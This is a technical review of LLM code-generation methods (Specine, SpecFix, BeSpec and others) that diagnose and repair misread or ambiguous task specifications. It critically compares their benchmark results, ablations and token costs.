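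So the list of possible additions matters more than diagnosing what the model misread. Diagnosis does seem to help, since choosing rules by comparison scores 4.0 points higher than choosing them at random, and using the lifted specification scores 3.0 points higher than using ordinary test feedback. These gains are useful but much smaller than the full improvement the paper attributes to specification alignment.

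Tian and Chen also counted how often the pass ratio rose after they applied each rule. The three most useful rules were examples with explanations (14.48% of problems), purpose (13.54%) and output requirements (11.59%). They recommend that developers focus on these three when writing specifications for a model.

That advice is sensible, but the percentages are probably too high. Every time Specine applies a rule, it also generates a new program, and the rule is credited whenever that program is better, even by chance. Akli and colleagues found that even typos fixed hundreds of programs. A fair count would subtract the improvements that occur when the model writes another program from an unchanged specification. The top rule also goes beyond the specification's text.

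### When a failed test isn't a misreading

A program can fail a test because of any of the four faults or because the test itself is wrong, and Specine treats every such failure as a misreading of the specification.

The generated tests are often wrong. Tian and Chen ran them on the benchmarks' reference solutions and found that 60% to 73% were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. If 70% are correct and the errors are independent, a correct program passes three generated tests only 34% of the time (0.7³). The real figure should be higher, because wrong tests probably cluster on the harder problems, but Specine must still send many correct programs on for alignment.

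The Specine paper warns that aligning a specification the model has already read correctly can turn a correct program into a wrong one. Giving priority to public tests limits this risk, because a correct program passes all of them and can be replaced only by another that also passes them all and does better on the generated tests. If the generated tests are wrong, a wrong program may do better on them and replace the correct one.

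Tian and Chen argue that the generated tests still help because more than half are correct, so correct programs tend to pass more of them than wrong programs do. In the ablation, removing these tests lowers the average score by 2.6 points, which supports their argument. But the same model writes both the programs and the tests, so one misreading can lead to a wrong program and a matching wrong test, and the argument is weaker in those cases.

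The researchers examined 60 of the problems that Specine failed to solve. They attributed 23 failures to poor generated tests, 25 to wrongly applied rules and 12 to inaccurate lifted specifications. All three categories are faults in parts of Specine, so the analysis has no category for problems that the model read correctly but couldn't solve.

Xu and colleagues retested Specine on newer models and attributed only 143 of the 1,252 remaining failures to a weak specification. The retest allowed three rounds instead of ten. Specine's average Pass@1 was 1.0 and 2.6 points higher than PairCoder's with two models, and 1.2 points lower with gpt-5-mini.

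### What code shows about a reading

Even after a genuine failure, the lifted specification describes the program, which can contain coding mistakes that don't come from misreading. In the earlier example, the model correctly reads that the sort should be descending but reverses a comparison sign. An accurate description of its program would include "ascending order", so Specine would treat the mistake as a misreading and emphasize the word "descending". The new program may well pass, because the model is unlikely to make the same slip twice, and the result would then look like a corrected misreading.

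An inaccurate description causes a different problem. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of code match what the code does. They made small changes to working programs, asked a model to explain the old and new versions separately, and checked by hand whether the explanations revealed the change. One function returned the first element of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest element first. After they changed it to return the last element, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest.

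On 50 short programs written by people, with three changes to each, GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. Some of the missed changes were details that neither explanation mentioned. In other cases, the model described the standard algorithm that the code resembled. For example, when the researchers deleted a line from a sorting routine, GPT-4's explanation still included the deleted step.

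Tian and Chen's models came out between these two, so their lifted specifications probably contain many such errors. Contest programs are usually short, which makes them easier to describe correctly. In a separate set of programs, GPT-4's explanations revealed 76.5% of the changes to single functions but only 17.3% of the changes to programs with several classes and parallel threads.

For Specine's purpose, a description that misses a slip isn't always worse. If the model meant to sort in descending order but its code doesn't, "descending order" is wrong about the program but right about the model's reading. The aligner would then correctly find no difference, although the program would still be broken. But the lifter is given only the code, so it can't determine what the model meant. It may describe the actual behavior, the standard algorithm or a mixture of both. Newer models add another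 complication, because GPT-5.2 called the code a bug or said what it "should be" in about half of the cases where it noticed the change.

Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested how much of a fault remains in a description of the code. Eight models summarized faulty programs and then wrote new ones from the summary, without seeing the original task. For 164 HumanEval programs with a bug inserted by other researchers, a neutral summary led to a correct program in 26% to 45% of cases. In those cases, the summary usually described the program's purpose but not the bug. Telling the model that the code contained a bug before it wrote the summary raised the success rate to between 52% and 65%.

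By contrast, when the models summarized their own failed programs for MBPP tasks, neutral summaries led to a correct program in only 0.8% to 6.3% of cases. Twist and Zhang suggest that these summaries often carry over the misunderstanding that caused the original failure. If so, failed code preserves some of the model's reading of the specification, as Specine assumes.

However, these were also the tasks each model had found hardest, and some MBPP descriptions omit requirements. The models had to work without even those descriptions, so one would expect a low success rate from any of the four faults. Specine has an advantage here because its aligner can check the summary against the original specification.

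In *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object more generally that methods such as μFiX and Specine work backward from the model's output and never verify that the model understood the task. This objection fits Specine better than μFiX, whose hidden-answer check tests an explanation before the model writes any code.

Tian and Chen did not test Specine on errors with known causes, which would show how well lifting distinguishes a misreading from a slip. Researchers could give a model a specification that says "ascending" and treat its program as a misreading of the "descending" version. For a slip, they could take a correct program and reverse one comparison. If the lifter and aligner handle the two programs the same way, Specine's diagnosis only describes faulty output.

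### The same rule in whole projects

*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026), the successor to Specine, applies the same inference to larger tasks. Its agent starts from a bug report or feature request, collects relevant code from the project and turns both into a structured list of requirements, which it uses to write a patch and tests. If the patch fails any of the tests, the agent treats the requirements as potentially deficient and revises them, keeping the version with the best score.

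WiseSpec classifies every deficiency as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, and Tian describes these three types as exhaustive. They may cover the ways a requirement can be deficient, but WiseSpec must also assign one of them when the requirement is sound and only the code is faulty. WiseSpec also adds a good deal of information from the project's code that the original request lacked.

Tian tested WiseSpec on 100 tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Pro, WiseSpec solved 35% of the tasks, and Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same model, solved 24%. Part of that gap may be unrelated to requirements, because 16 of Claude Code's patches could not be applied to the project, while all of WiseSpec's could. On SWE-bench Verified, WiseSpec solved 51% with 93 usable patches, and Claude Code solved 46% with 77.

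With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, the gap on SWE-bench Pro narrowed to three tasks out of 100 (56% against 53%), which could easily be due to chance.

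## SpecFix: repairing ambiguous wording

Specine infers a model's reading from a single failed program, so it can mistake a coding error for a misreading. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpecFix, which has the model write 20 programs from the same description. A reading that the model strongly favors should appear in most of these programs, while a coding error should appear in only a few. SpecFix groups the programs by behavior and picks the behavior that matches the examples in the specification. It then rewrites the text so that the model produces that behavior more often.

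### Clusters, entropy and consistency

Two programs belong to the same semantic cluster if they give the same outputs for all valid inputs. No general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, as *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) explains, so tools compare outputs on a limited set of inputs. In SpecFix, the model writes these inputs, which must include some that make programs with different behavior give different outputs. For example, the two readings of "unique elements" both turn [1,2,3] into [1,2,3], so telling them apart requires an input with a repeated number.

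One HumanEval problem requires a function that encodes a message. The function should swap the case of all letters and replace each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet, so "test" becomes "TGST". Of the 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, two did this correctly. The other 18 swapped the case of only the consonants, which gives "TgST". The programs form two clusters, with 10% and 90% of the programs.

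Semantic entropy measures how widely the programs spread over the clusters. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar devised it in 2023 for answers in ordinary language, and Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted it to code. If p is a cluster's share of the programs, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all clusters. It is 0 when every program behaves the same and about 3.0 (ln 20) when 20 programs all behave differently. For the encoding problem, it is −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9), or about 0.33. (Jia and colleagues give 0.469 because they use logarithms to base 2.)

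Entropy doesn't depend on which cluster is right. For that, SpecFix uses the examples in the description:

example consistency = Σ p × (share of the examples that the cluster's programs pass)

The encoding problem has two examples. The small cluster passes both and the large one passes neither, so the consistency is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

A successful rewrite lowers the entropy, ideally to 0, and raises the consistency, ideally to 1. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two targets, and an earlier version also reversed the inequality signs.) For the encoding problem, SpecFix put the two operations in separate sentences and began the second with "Additionally". DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a correct program every time.

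Jia and colleagues call the original description ambiguous, but "all letters" plainly includes the vowels, so the 18 wrong programs look more like misperception. The rewrite also added no information, which makes this a good example of a misreading that rearranging the words can fix. The rise from 10% to 100% is hard to explain by sampling luck, although some other small edit might have worked as well.

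### Twenty programs with the same mistake

In another task, the program receives a list of connections between nodes and must "remove all connections that repeat between the same nodes". This could mean removing every copy of a repeated connection or removing all but the first. The description includes an example in which [(1,2), (2,3), (2,1)] becomes [(2,3)]. Since (1,2) and (2,1) join the same nodes and both disappear, the writer must have wanted to remove every copy.

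All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first copy and returned [(1,2), (2,3)]. The entropy was zero, yet every program contradicted an example in the prompt.

ClarifyGPT (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier tool that asks the user clarifying questions, can't detect this kind of mistake. It treats a description as ambiguous if the sampled programs disagree on any test input, which is the same as an entropy above zero. If they all agree, it submits one of them without asking anything, so for the connections task it would submit a wrong program.

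Agreement shows only that the model consistently produces code for one reading. *Functional Entropy* (2026) points out that a single cluster gives zero entropy and the highest possible confidence whether or not the code is correct. Here, that tendency may well come from training data, since programmers who remove duplicates usually want to keep one copy.

In Jia and colleagues' results, SpecFix rewrote every description that ClarifyGPT's test flagged, plus some others, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. (The counts for the remaining combination are inconsistent.) The additional descriptions make up about 9% of the rewrites and should be ones for which all 20 programs agreed but failed an example. Most of the rewrites are therefore of descriptions for which the programs disagree.

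Disagreement between programs doesn't prove ambiguity either. If one program in 20 has a reversed comparison sign, it forms its own cluster and the entropy rises above zero. SpecFix changed 77% of the LiveCodeBench descriptions, compared with 29% on HumanEval+ and 25% on MBPP+, which are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests. Contest problems are much harder than short tasks written by crowdworkers, so more of the programs contain bugs that make their outputs differ. The contest problems are unlikely to be three times as ambiguous. Xu and colleagues object that even when the wording is at fault, the disagreement doesn't show which part of the specification caused it.

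### From programs to new wording

SpecFix works in rounds, usually up to three:

1. The model extracts the examples from the description and writes test inputs.
2. The model writes 20 programs, and SpecFix clusters them by their outputs.
3. If any cluster passes every example, SpecFix selects the largest such cluster and rejects the rest.
4. If no cluster does, the model repairs a program from the largest cluster, using the examples as tests. SpecFix selects the repaired program and rejects the original.
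5. The model receives the description along with the selected and rejected programs and their outputs. It has to find the wording that allowed both behaviors and revise it concisely so that only the selected one fits.
6. The model writes 20 new programs from the revised text, and SpecFix measures entropy and consistency again.

Jia and colleagues call step 5 contrastive specification inference. They found that models do badly when simply told to remove ambiguity, perhaps because it is harder for a model to predict how a change of wording will affect its own code than to compare two programs.

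An MBPP problem shows why step 4 is useful. The program must compute the surface area of a square pyramid from its "base edge and height", and the example gives 33 for base edge 3 and height 4. "Height" could mean the vertical height or the slant height, which is measured up the middle of a sloping face. With the slant height, the area is 3² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33, which matches the example. With the vertical height, the slant height is √(1.5² + 4²), or about 4.27, and the area is about 34.6.

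All 20 programs treated the given height as the vertical height. When μFix had DeepSeek-V3 explain the example, the model calculated 34.6 and attributed the difference from 33 to rounding. Under SpecFix, the model repaired a program by deleting the line that calculated the slant height. Comparing the old and new programs showed the cause, and the revised description says "slant height".

The algorithm printed in the paper keeps a revision only if entropy falls and consistency rises. This rule would reject the repairs of the pyramid and connections tasks, because both tasks already had zero entropy. The paper reports both repairs as successes, so the software must use a looser rule.

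SpecFix draws only on the specification, including its examples. But turning an example into a rule can require a guess, as with "unique elements". An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), includes a task about extracting the values "between quotation marks" from a string. The example uses double quotation marks, and SpecFix's revised text asks only for values in double quotation marks. That fits the example, but a user who also wanted single quotation marks would get the wrong program. Jia and colleagues present this as a successful repair, and Pass@1, the measure they use, did go up.

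### Gains and harmful rewrites

The published experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025. The scoring tests differed from the examples in the descriptions. This table shows the average change in Pass@1 across the four models, in percentage points:

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
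| Original description (Pass@1) | 84% | 78% | 32% |
| Model told to resolve any ambiguity itself | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| ClarifyGPT, with the model answering its own questions | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| μFix | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| SpecFix | +4.8 | +2.7 | +3.6 |

SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions and raised Pass@1 on those from 37% to 48%, a gain of about 11 percentage points, or 30.9% in relative terms. Jia and colleagues report a gain of 4.09 points over all problems, but the scores they print give an average gain of 3.7 points. The earlier version of the paper covered three of the models and left out LiveCodeBench. In that version, SpecFix changed 23.93% of the descriptions, with a relative gain of 33.66% on those. It reported an overall gain of 4.3 points, but 4.3% is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 3.6 points.

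μFix had raised ChatGPT's HumanEval score by 16 points in Tian and colleagues' experiments, so its failure here is surprising. It did help on the HumanEval+ descriptions that SpecFix had changed, by about 8 points on average, compared with SpecFix's 17. It must therefore have lowered scores on the others. Part of SpecFix's advantage comes from leaving a description alone when the programs agree and pass the examples.

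The share of problems for which at least one program in ten was correct rose only from 71.8% to 72.1% on average. So SpecFix mostly made correct programs more frequent on problems that the model could already solve some of the time. Fixing a misreading shared by every program should instead take a problem from no correct programs to some. This happened on the connections and pyramid tasks, but they aren't typical of the overall gain.

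For problems that a model sometimes solves, choosing among several programs is an alternative to rewriting. Jia and colleagues measured how often the most common behavior among 20 programs was correct. With the original descriptions, this vote scored 1.2 points higher than a single program, about a third of SpecFix's gain, without using the examples. Choosing a program from the largest cluster that passes the examples would probably do better, and it would have solved the encoding problem without rewriting. SpecFix already computes that cluster in step 3, but the paper doesn't report how well a program from it would score.

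Rewriting improves on voting alone, though. The most common behavior was correct 3.3 percentage points more often with the revised descriptions than with the originals.

Most of SpecFix's benefit depends on the examples. When Jia and colleagues removed example consistency from SpecFix, Pass@1 fell by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.9 points when they removed entropy. Without the examples, SpecFix can only reinforce whichever reading is already most common.

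In the earlier version, about 32% of the rewritten descriptions raised Pass@1, 11% lowered it and the rest made no difference. Yet entropy fell in about 80% of cases, so making a model's programs agree is much easier than making them correct.

The published paper reports that only 3.2% of rewrites were harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier version's counts, because both versions report the same number of changed descriptions for the models and benchmarks they share. Jia and colleagues attribute most of the harmful rewrites to majority voting. When a correct and an incorrect cluster are about the same size, SpecFix can easily pick the incorrect one and rewrite the description to match its behavior.

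The rewrites were shorter than those of ClarifyGPT and μFix but not always minimal. SpecFix lengthened LiveCodeBench descriptions by an average of 16% and HumanEval+ descriptions by 27%, but it more than doubled the length of MBPP+ descriptions. MBPP descriptions average only about 15 words, so the added text may be just a sentence or two, but that is enough to add a requirement. Each repair took about 37 seconds and 6,800 tokens.

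### Rewrites that help other models

Jia and colleagues tested whether SpecFix makes descriptions clearer or merely finds wording that suits the model used for the repair. They gave each model the descriptions that SpecFix had repaired using the other three, because a clearer description should help any model that reads it.

Pass@1 rose in 30 of the 36 combinations, by a relative 10.48% on average. The earlier version reported 9.6% for three models. The absolute gain was about 3.6 points for the other models, compared with 11 for the model used in the repair. The other models had started only about five points higher on these descriptions, so having less room to improve explains little of the difference. Roughly a third of the benefit therefore carried over to them, and the rest was specific to the model used in the repair.

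The descriptions that SpecFix changed also tended to be hard for every model. On the original wording of the 33 HumanEval+ descriptions that it changed for DeepSeek-V3, the other three models scored between 45% and 52%, compared with between 82% and 84% on the whole benchmark.

The gains that carried over are more plausibly due to added information than to chance. Akli and colleagues found that typos fix many programs but break slightly more, so arbitrary edits shouldn't raise the average. The model that revises the description has just seen a program that passes the examples, and it can add information from that program to the text. The phrase "slant height" would help any model, including one that had noticed the ambiguity and guessed wrong. A hint about a difficult step would also help, even if the original wording was clear.

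Another possibility is that the models all misread a description that people would find clear, because they learned from much of the same public code. Rewriting would still be useful, but the fault would lie in the models rather than the text. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking programmers what they think the original descriptions mean, which Jia and colleagues did not do.

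Some rewrites helped only the model that produced them. When GPT-4o-mini revised MBPP+ descriptions, its own score rose by 8 points, but the scores of the other three models fell by 3 to 6 points. A developer who repairs a specification with one model and then switches to another could get worse results than with the original.

### When the examples are wrong or missing

SpecFix treats every example as correct, so if a user makes a mistake in an example, SpecFix will rewrite a correct description to match it. Jia and colleagues found that 5 of 542 descriptions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ had examples that conflicted with the reference solution, which led SpecFix to make incorrect repairs. That rate is below 1%, but it may be higher for everyday requests because benchmark builders check their examples.

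Many specifications have no examples. In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that SpecFix relies on examples too heavily for hardware design, where engineers seldom have reliable tests early on. They test two alternatives on Verilog, a language for describing circuits. In the first, a model finds pairs of conflicting statements, an engineer decides which statement to trust, and the model corrects the other. The second leaves the specification unchanged, groups the generated designs by behavior, and picks a design from the group that agrees best with the rest. Rewriting worked on short specifications but became less reliable on long ones, where choosing among designs often worked better. Zhao and colleagues had deliberately inserted the defects, so choosing among designs can evidently help even when the specification itself is at fault.

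Few comparisons use more ordinary software requests. *ReqEvolve* (2026) tested SpecFix on 72 user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants from a program. SpecFix succeeded in 70.5% of runs and the ReqEvolve system in 89.2%. According to the paper, the comparison isn't entirely fair because SpecFix targets technical requirements.

### Asking the user

When neither the text nor an example settles the meaning, the user may be the only one who can. ClarifyGPT picks one program from each cluster, prompts the model to identify why they differ, and turns the differences into questions. For "write a function to sort a list of elements", it asks whether the order should be ascending or descending. It then appends the questions and answers to the description, so this rewrite adds information supplied by the user.

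Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 on 427 MBPP problems. It flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with Python experience answered the questions, with three people answering for each problem. Pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. GPT-Engineer, a tool that generates questions for every task whether or not it is ambiguous, reached 73.8%.

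The participants had not written the tasks, so they consulted unit tests with expected outputs to learn what each program should do. They could therefore have passed on answers from the scoring tests. But the gain was nearly as large, 8.7 points, on a version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per problem, which suggests that they conveyed real requirements rather than a few specific outputs. Real users know what they want but may not have considered every unusual input, so their answers could be less complete.

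ClarifyGPT's results also depended on demonstrations of each step. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 itself answered ClarifyGPT's questions, with access to the tests. ClarifyGPT raised the average score on four benchmarks from 68.0% to 75.8% when its prompts included three worked demonstrations, but only to 68.6% without them.

Jia and colleagues tested a version of ClarifyGPT with no user, in which the model answered its own clarifying questions using the examples in the description. For the encoding problem, it generated five questions. Only one concerned the difference between the clusters, and the model's answer to it was unclear. Correct programs made up 10% of the total before the clarifications, and there were none afterwards. This is good evidence that a model can't replace the user by answering its own questions, but it isn't evidence against asking a person.

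Jia and colleagues also tested a version of SpecFix that asks the user to choose between two programs when no cluster is much larger than the others. It asked about 10.8% of the rewrites, which amounts to about one description in 21. Asking cut the share of harmful rewrites from 3.2% to 1.6%. The "user" was a simulation that always chose the cluster passing more of the hidden tests, so a real person would probably do somewhat worse.

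Reading two programs is also a lot of work for someone who wanted a model to write the code. In a simpler version from Zhao and colleagues, the engineer confirms the right behavior for one input on which the two largest groups differ. For the connections task, the question could be whether [(1,2), (2,3), (2,1)] should become [(2,3)] or [(1,2), (2,3)].

But a tool that relies on disagreement wouldn't ask that question, because all 20 programs gave the same answer. SpecFix would also have missed the problem without the example. Some researchers therefore work on getting models to notice gaps in the text itself. *ClarifyCoder* (2025) trains models on artificial examples to recognize an unclear request and ask about it before coding. *Ambig-SWE* tests whether coding agents can detect missing information, ask useful questions and use the answers.

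## BeSpec: separating misread specifications from faulty code

Specine and SpecFix both work backward from the output of finished programs, so neither can reliably distinguish a misreading from a coding error. BeSpec, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2026, has the model write down its reading of the specification before it writes any code. BeSpec then checks programs against small parts of that reading. When a check fails, the model has to decide whether the error is in the specification or the program.

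### The erase game

Xu and colleagues explain the method with a contest problem. You have a list of whole numbers and may erase the number in position i if it isn't divisible by i + 1. You can repeat this as often as you like. The program must print YES if you can erase the whole list and NO if you can't.

In the list [1,3], the 1 is in position 1 and isn't divisible by 2, so you can erase it. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, you can erase it too, because it isn't divisible by 2, and the answer is YES. But if the 3 stays in position 2, you can't erase it, because it is divisible by 3, and the answer is NO.

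The text doesn't state whether positions change after a deletion, but the intended answer relies on them changing. Xu and colleagues think a reader could infer this from the examples or from convention. But the two examples they quote don't help, because [1,2,3] and [7,7] both give YES whether or not positions change.

The two readings lead to different algorithms. The game appears to come from Codeforces problem 1604C. In a Codeforces discussion started by Wasif_Shahzad, a commenter explains that the official solution looks for any number from 2 to i + 1 that does not divide the element in position i. This works only if positions change, because earlier deletions can then move the element forward, where a smaller number must not divide it. A program for fixed positions would check only i + 1. That program could implement its reading correctly, so debugging the code would not help.

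### From clauses to a diagnosis

BeSpec works through these steps:

1. The model rewrites the description as a structured specification. This gives the input and output layout line by line, followed by numbered clauses that each state one requirement. Every clause has one of seven types: input object, term, condition, process, objective, output or constraint. Clauses must not describe an algorithm.
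2. The model predicts "behaviors", meaning properties that a correct program should have. It writes them as small Python checks and links each one to a clause.
3. The model writes 20 programs from the structured specification, along with inputs to run them on. These inputs need no expected outputs.
4. BeSpec runs the programs and looks for mismatches with the predictions. For each mismatch, it checks whether the original description really requires the predicted behavior, and drops the prediction if not.
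5. For each confirmed violation, the model decides whether a clause is unclear, missing or wrong, or whether the program has an error that better wording wouldn't prevent.
6. If a clause is at fault, the model repairs it or adds a new one, then writes new programs. BeSpec allows up to three rounds.
7. BeSpec rejects programs that fail a public example and submits the one that satisfies the most remaining behaviors. Fewer crashes break a tie.

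In the erase game, the first structured specification describes the list, the rule for erasing, the operation and the goal, but not what happens to positions after a number is erased. The programs disagree on [1,3]. The model attributes this to a missing clause and adds one stating that the remaining numbers are renumbered from the front. The new programs all print YES.

Predicting a behavior is usually easier than predicting a complete output. To write an ordinary test for the erase game, the model has to work out the answer for a particular list, which can require solving the problem. It can much more easily predict that every output line must be YES or NO, or that a list with a single number x gives YES exactly when x is odd. Some behaviors compare two runs. For "return the distinct elements in descending order", shuffling the input should not change the output. A program that sorts in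 ascending order also passes that check, so a single behavior is usually weak evidence that a program is correct.

When models write tests, they often get the complete outputs wrong, as Tian and Chen found with Specine. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) reports that its test writer got 75.6% of 1,039 outputs right on APPS and 70.8% of 541 on CodeContests.

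The validation in step 4 can also fail when the programs share a misreading. BeSpec first checks the public examples. If they don't settle the matter, it relies on agreement among the programs that pass every example, and only then on a judge model that sees the original description and the two competing behaviors. If all 20 programs for the erase game kept the old positions, they would all pass the two examples, and BeSpec could reject a correct prediction that positions change because the programs agree.

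The erase game also isn't a misreading in the strict sense, because the description leaves the rule open. BeSpec adds the rule, so the repair is right only if the model's idea of the convention matches the writer's. BeSpec's "specification defects" include both unstated rules and clear requirements that the model dropped when it wrote the clauses. The diagnosis therefore separates faults in the specification from faults in the code, but it doesn't distinguish between misperception, ambiguity and underspecification.

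### Checking the predictions and repairs

Xu and colleagues audited BeSpec on 40 problems with each of three models. They checked the predicted behaviors against reference solutions or programs that passed all the hidden tests. They also compared the specifications, both before and after repair, with the original descriptions.

| Model | Accepted behaviors that were wrong | Improvements to the specification | Wrong fixes |
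|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0 of 88 | 18 | 2 |
| qwen3-coder-30b | 8 of 83 | 21 | 6 |
| glm-4.7-flash | 23 of 104 | 16 | 4 |

The highest of these error rates, 22%, is still lower than the rates for model-written tests above. The comparison makes the behaviors look somewhat more accurate than they are, because BeSpec had already discarded the predictions it classified as unnecessary, and the researchers could count only those they could check.

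Improvements outnumbered wrong fixes by 55 to 12. Only one of the 12 runs with a wrong fix involved a false behavior. In the others, the model added a false rule or removed a correct one while diagnosing the problem or rewriting the clause. So the repair can damage the specification even when the predictions are sound. The audit also doesn't measure how often the model attributed a coding error to the text, or the reverse. Measuring that would require an experiment on programs with known faults, which Specine also lacks.

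In 10 of the 120 runs, every program reflected the same misinterpretation, and a public example exposed it each time. Without those examples, BeSpec could easily have missed these cases, though Xu and colleagues present examples as useful but optional.

### Specine, SpecFix and μFiX on newer models

The main experiment covers 877 problems from CodeContests, xCodeEval, APPS and LiveCodeBench. Xu and colleagues scored the CodeContests and APPS programs twice, once with the original private tests and once with an extended set, which makes six settings. They allowed every iterative method three rounds and gave both BeSpec and SpecFix a pool of 20 programs. This table shows the mean Pass@1 over the six settings for BeSpec and eight of its nine competitors. The last column gives the tokens used per problem, in thousands, with the models in the same order.

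| Method | qwen3-coder-30b | glm-4.7-flash | gpt-5-mini | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.2% | 20.3% | 50.7% | 1.4 / 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Structured plan before coding | 27.7% | 21.1% | 49.0% | 3.2 / 8.1 / 6.9 |
| Self-repair | 30.6% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 10.7 / 25.0 / 14.9 |
| μFiX | 30.9% | 28.7% | 56.3% | 8.4 / 21.8 / 12.8 |
| SpecFix | 31.8% | 30.3% | 61.8% | 129.1 / 292.7 / 225.5 |
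| AgentCoder | 28.2% | 31.5% | 62.9% | 10.3 / 29.6 / 20.3 |
| Specine | 35.6% | 34.8% | 63.4% | 25.4 / 61.9 / 33.5 |
| PairCoder | 34.6% | 32.2% | 64.6% | 23.4 / 67.6 / 31.0 |
| BeSpec | 44.0% | 41.3% | 70.6% | 60.3 / 122.1 / 104.7 |

BeSpec had the highest Pass@1 in all 18 combinations of model and setting. Its average lead over the best competitor was 8.4 percentage points (23.6% in relative terms) with qwen3-coder, 6.5 points (18.7%) with glm and 6.0 points (9.3%) with gpt-5-mini.

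BeSpec used 31 to 43 times as many tokens as a single plain attempt and about two to three times as many as PairCoder. It averaged 6 to 19 minutes per problem. Xu and colleagues did not compare BeSpec with plain resampling using the same number of tokens.

The older rewriting methods did less well in the retest than their own papers suggest. *A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation via Multi-Plan Exploration* (2024) introduced PairCoder, which never rewrites the specification. Specine had beaten PairCoder in all 20 of Tian and Chen's combinations, but in the retest it won nine of 18, lost eight and tied one. Its average score with gpt-5-mini was also lower than PairCoder's.

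The limit of three rounds may have hurt Specine, which gained more from extra rounds than its competitors did. But Tian and Chen found that Specine led at every limit from one round to ten, so the lower limit can't be the whole explanation. The models were also newer and could write longer answers. Tian and Chen had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which may have hurt methods that need space to write plans.

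μFiX did no more than one point better than ordinary self-repair with any model, although it spends its effort on how the model understands the examples. SpecFix gained 10 to 13 points over a plain prompt, much more than the gain of about 4 points that Jia and colleagues had reported. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the retest let SpecFix choose a program from its pool, whereas Jia and colleagues scored ordinary programs written from the revised text.

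### Restructuring without checks

One ablation tests restructuring more directly than anything in the Specine or SpecFix papers. In it, the model writes the structured specification and then uses it to write a program, with no behaviors, checks or repairs. Xu and colleagues ran this variant only with qwen3-coder.

Restructuring the description raised mean Pass@1 to 28.1%, from 19.2% with the plain prompt. The rewrite is supposed to preserve the information in the text, although the model could have added a rule of its own. But the same model scored 27.7% when it wrote a structured plan from the unchanged description. Restructuring did better than planning in three settings and worse in the other three. The benefit may therefore come from writing something down before coding, whether or not it makes the specification easier to read.

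Some of the gain on CodeContests could come from better input parsing rather than a better grasp of the task. With the original private tests, the share of problems solved rose from 5.5% with the plain prompt to 17.0% with the structured specification, which begins with the exact input layout. The programs that failed with the plain prompt passed only about 3% of their tests on average. Subtle misreadings rarely produce scores that low, since a program that solves a slightly different problem usually gets some answers right. Crashes and badly parsed input are more likely causes.

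With gpt-5-mini, the structured plan scored slightly lower than the plain prompt (49.0% against 50.7%). Restructuring might not help that model either, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

The BeSpec paper attributes the gap between restructuring alone (28.1%) and full BeSpec (44.0%) to the behaviors. However, restructuring alone also lacks the pool of programs, the filter that uses public examples and the chance to try again. BeSpec with only two programs per round averaged 38.8%, so most of the gap closes without a large pool. This 10.7-point gain over restructuring alone has four possible causes: repairing clauses, checking behaviors, filtering by examples and having a few more attempts.

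Increasing the pool from two programs to 20 added the remaining 5.2 points, but the average did not rise steadily. It was 42.1% with four programs, 39.1% with eight and 43.1% with ten. On CodeContests with the original tests, the score rose from 32.1% with eight programs to 42.4% with ten, a difference of 17 problems out of 165. Two extra programs can hardly explain that gain, so random variation in these results must be large, and a lead of a few points in a single setting is weak evidence of a real difference.

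The average number of rounds fell from 1.97 to 1.58 as the pool grew. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good program from the start, so choosing among programs can partly replace repairing the specification.

### Choosing among 20 programs

To see how much of the gain comes from selection, Xu and colleagues generated 20 programs for each of a model's 40 audited problems and picked one per problem without refining the specification. They tried majority voting, which picks the program that most often gives the most common output, and a method they call CodeT, which picks a program from the largest group with identical outputs.

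Pass@1 was lower with majority voting and with the BeSpec paper's version of CodeT than with BeSpec. With gpt-5-mini, the relative drops were only 4.7% and 6.1%, respectively. They were 24.6% and 25.6% with qwen3-coder, and 26.9% and 40.3% with glm.

BeSpec averages 77.0% with gpt-5-mini on the four benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for a plain prompt, counting only the extended tests for CodeContests and the original ones for APPS. If the 40 problems behind these drops are typical, majority voting would score about 73.3%, keeping roughly 80% of BeSpec's gain. By the same calculation, it would keep about half of the gain with qwen3-coder and two fifths with glm. These estimates are rough because each of the 40 problems is worth 2.5 points.

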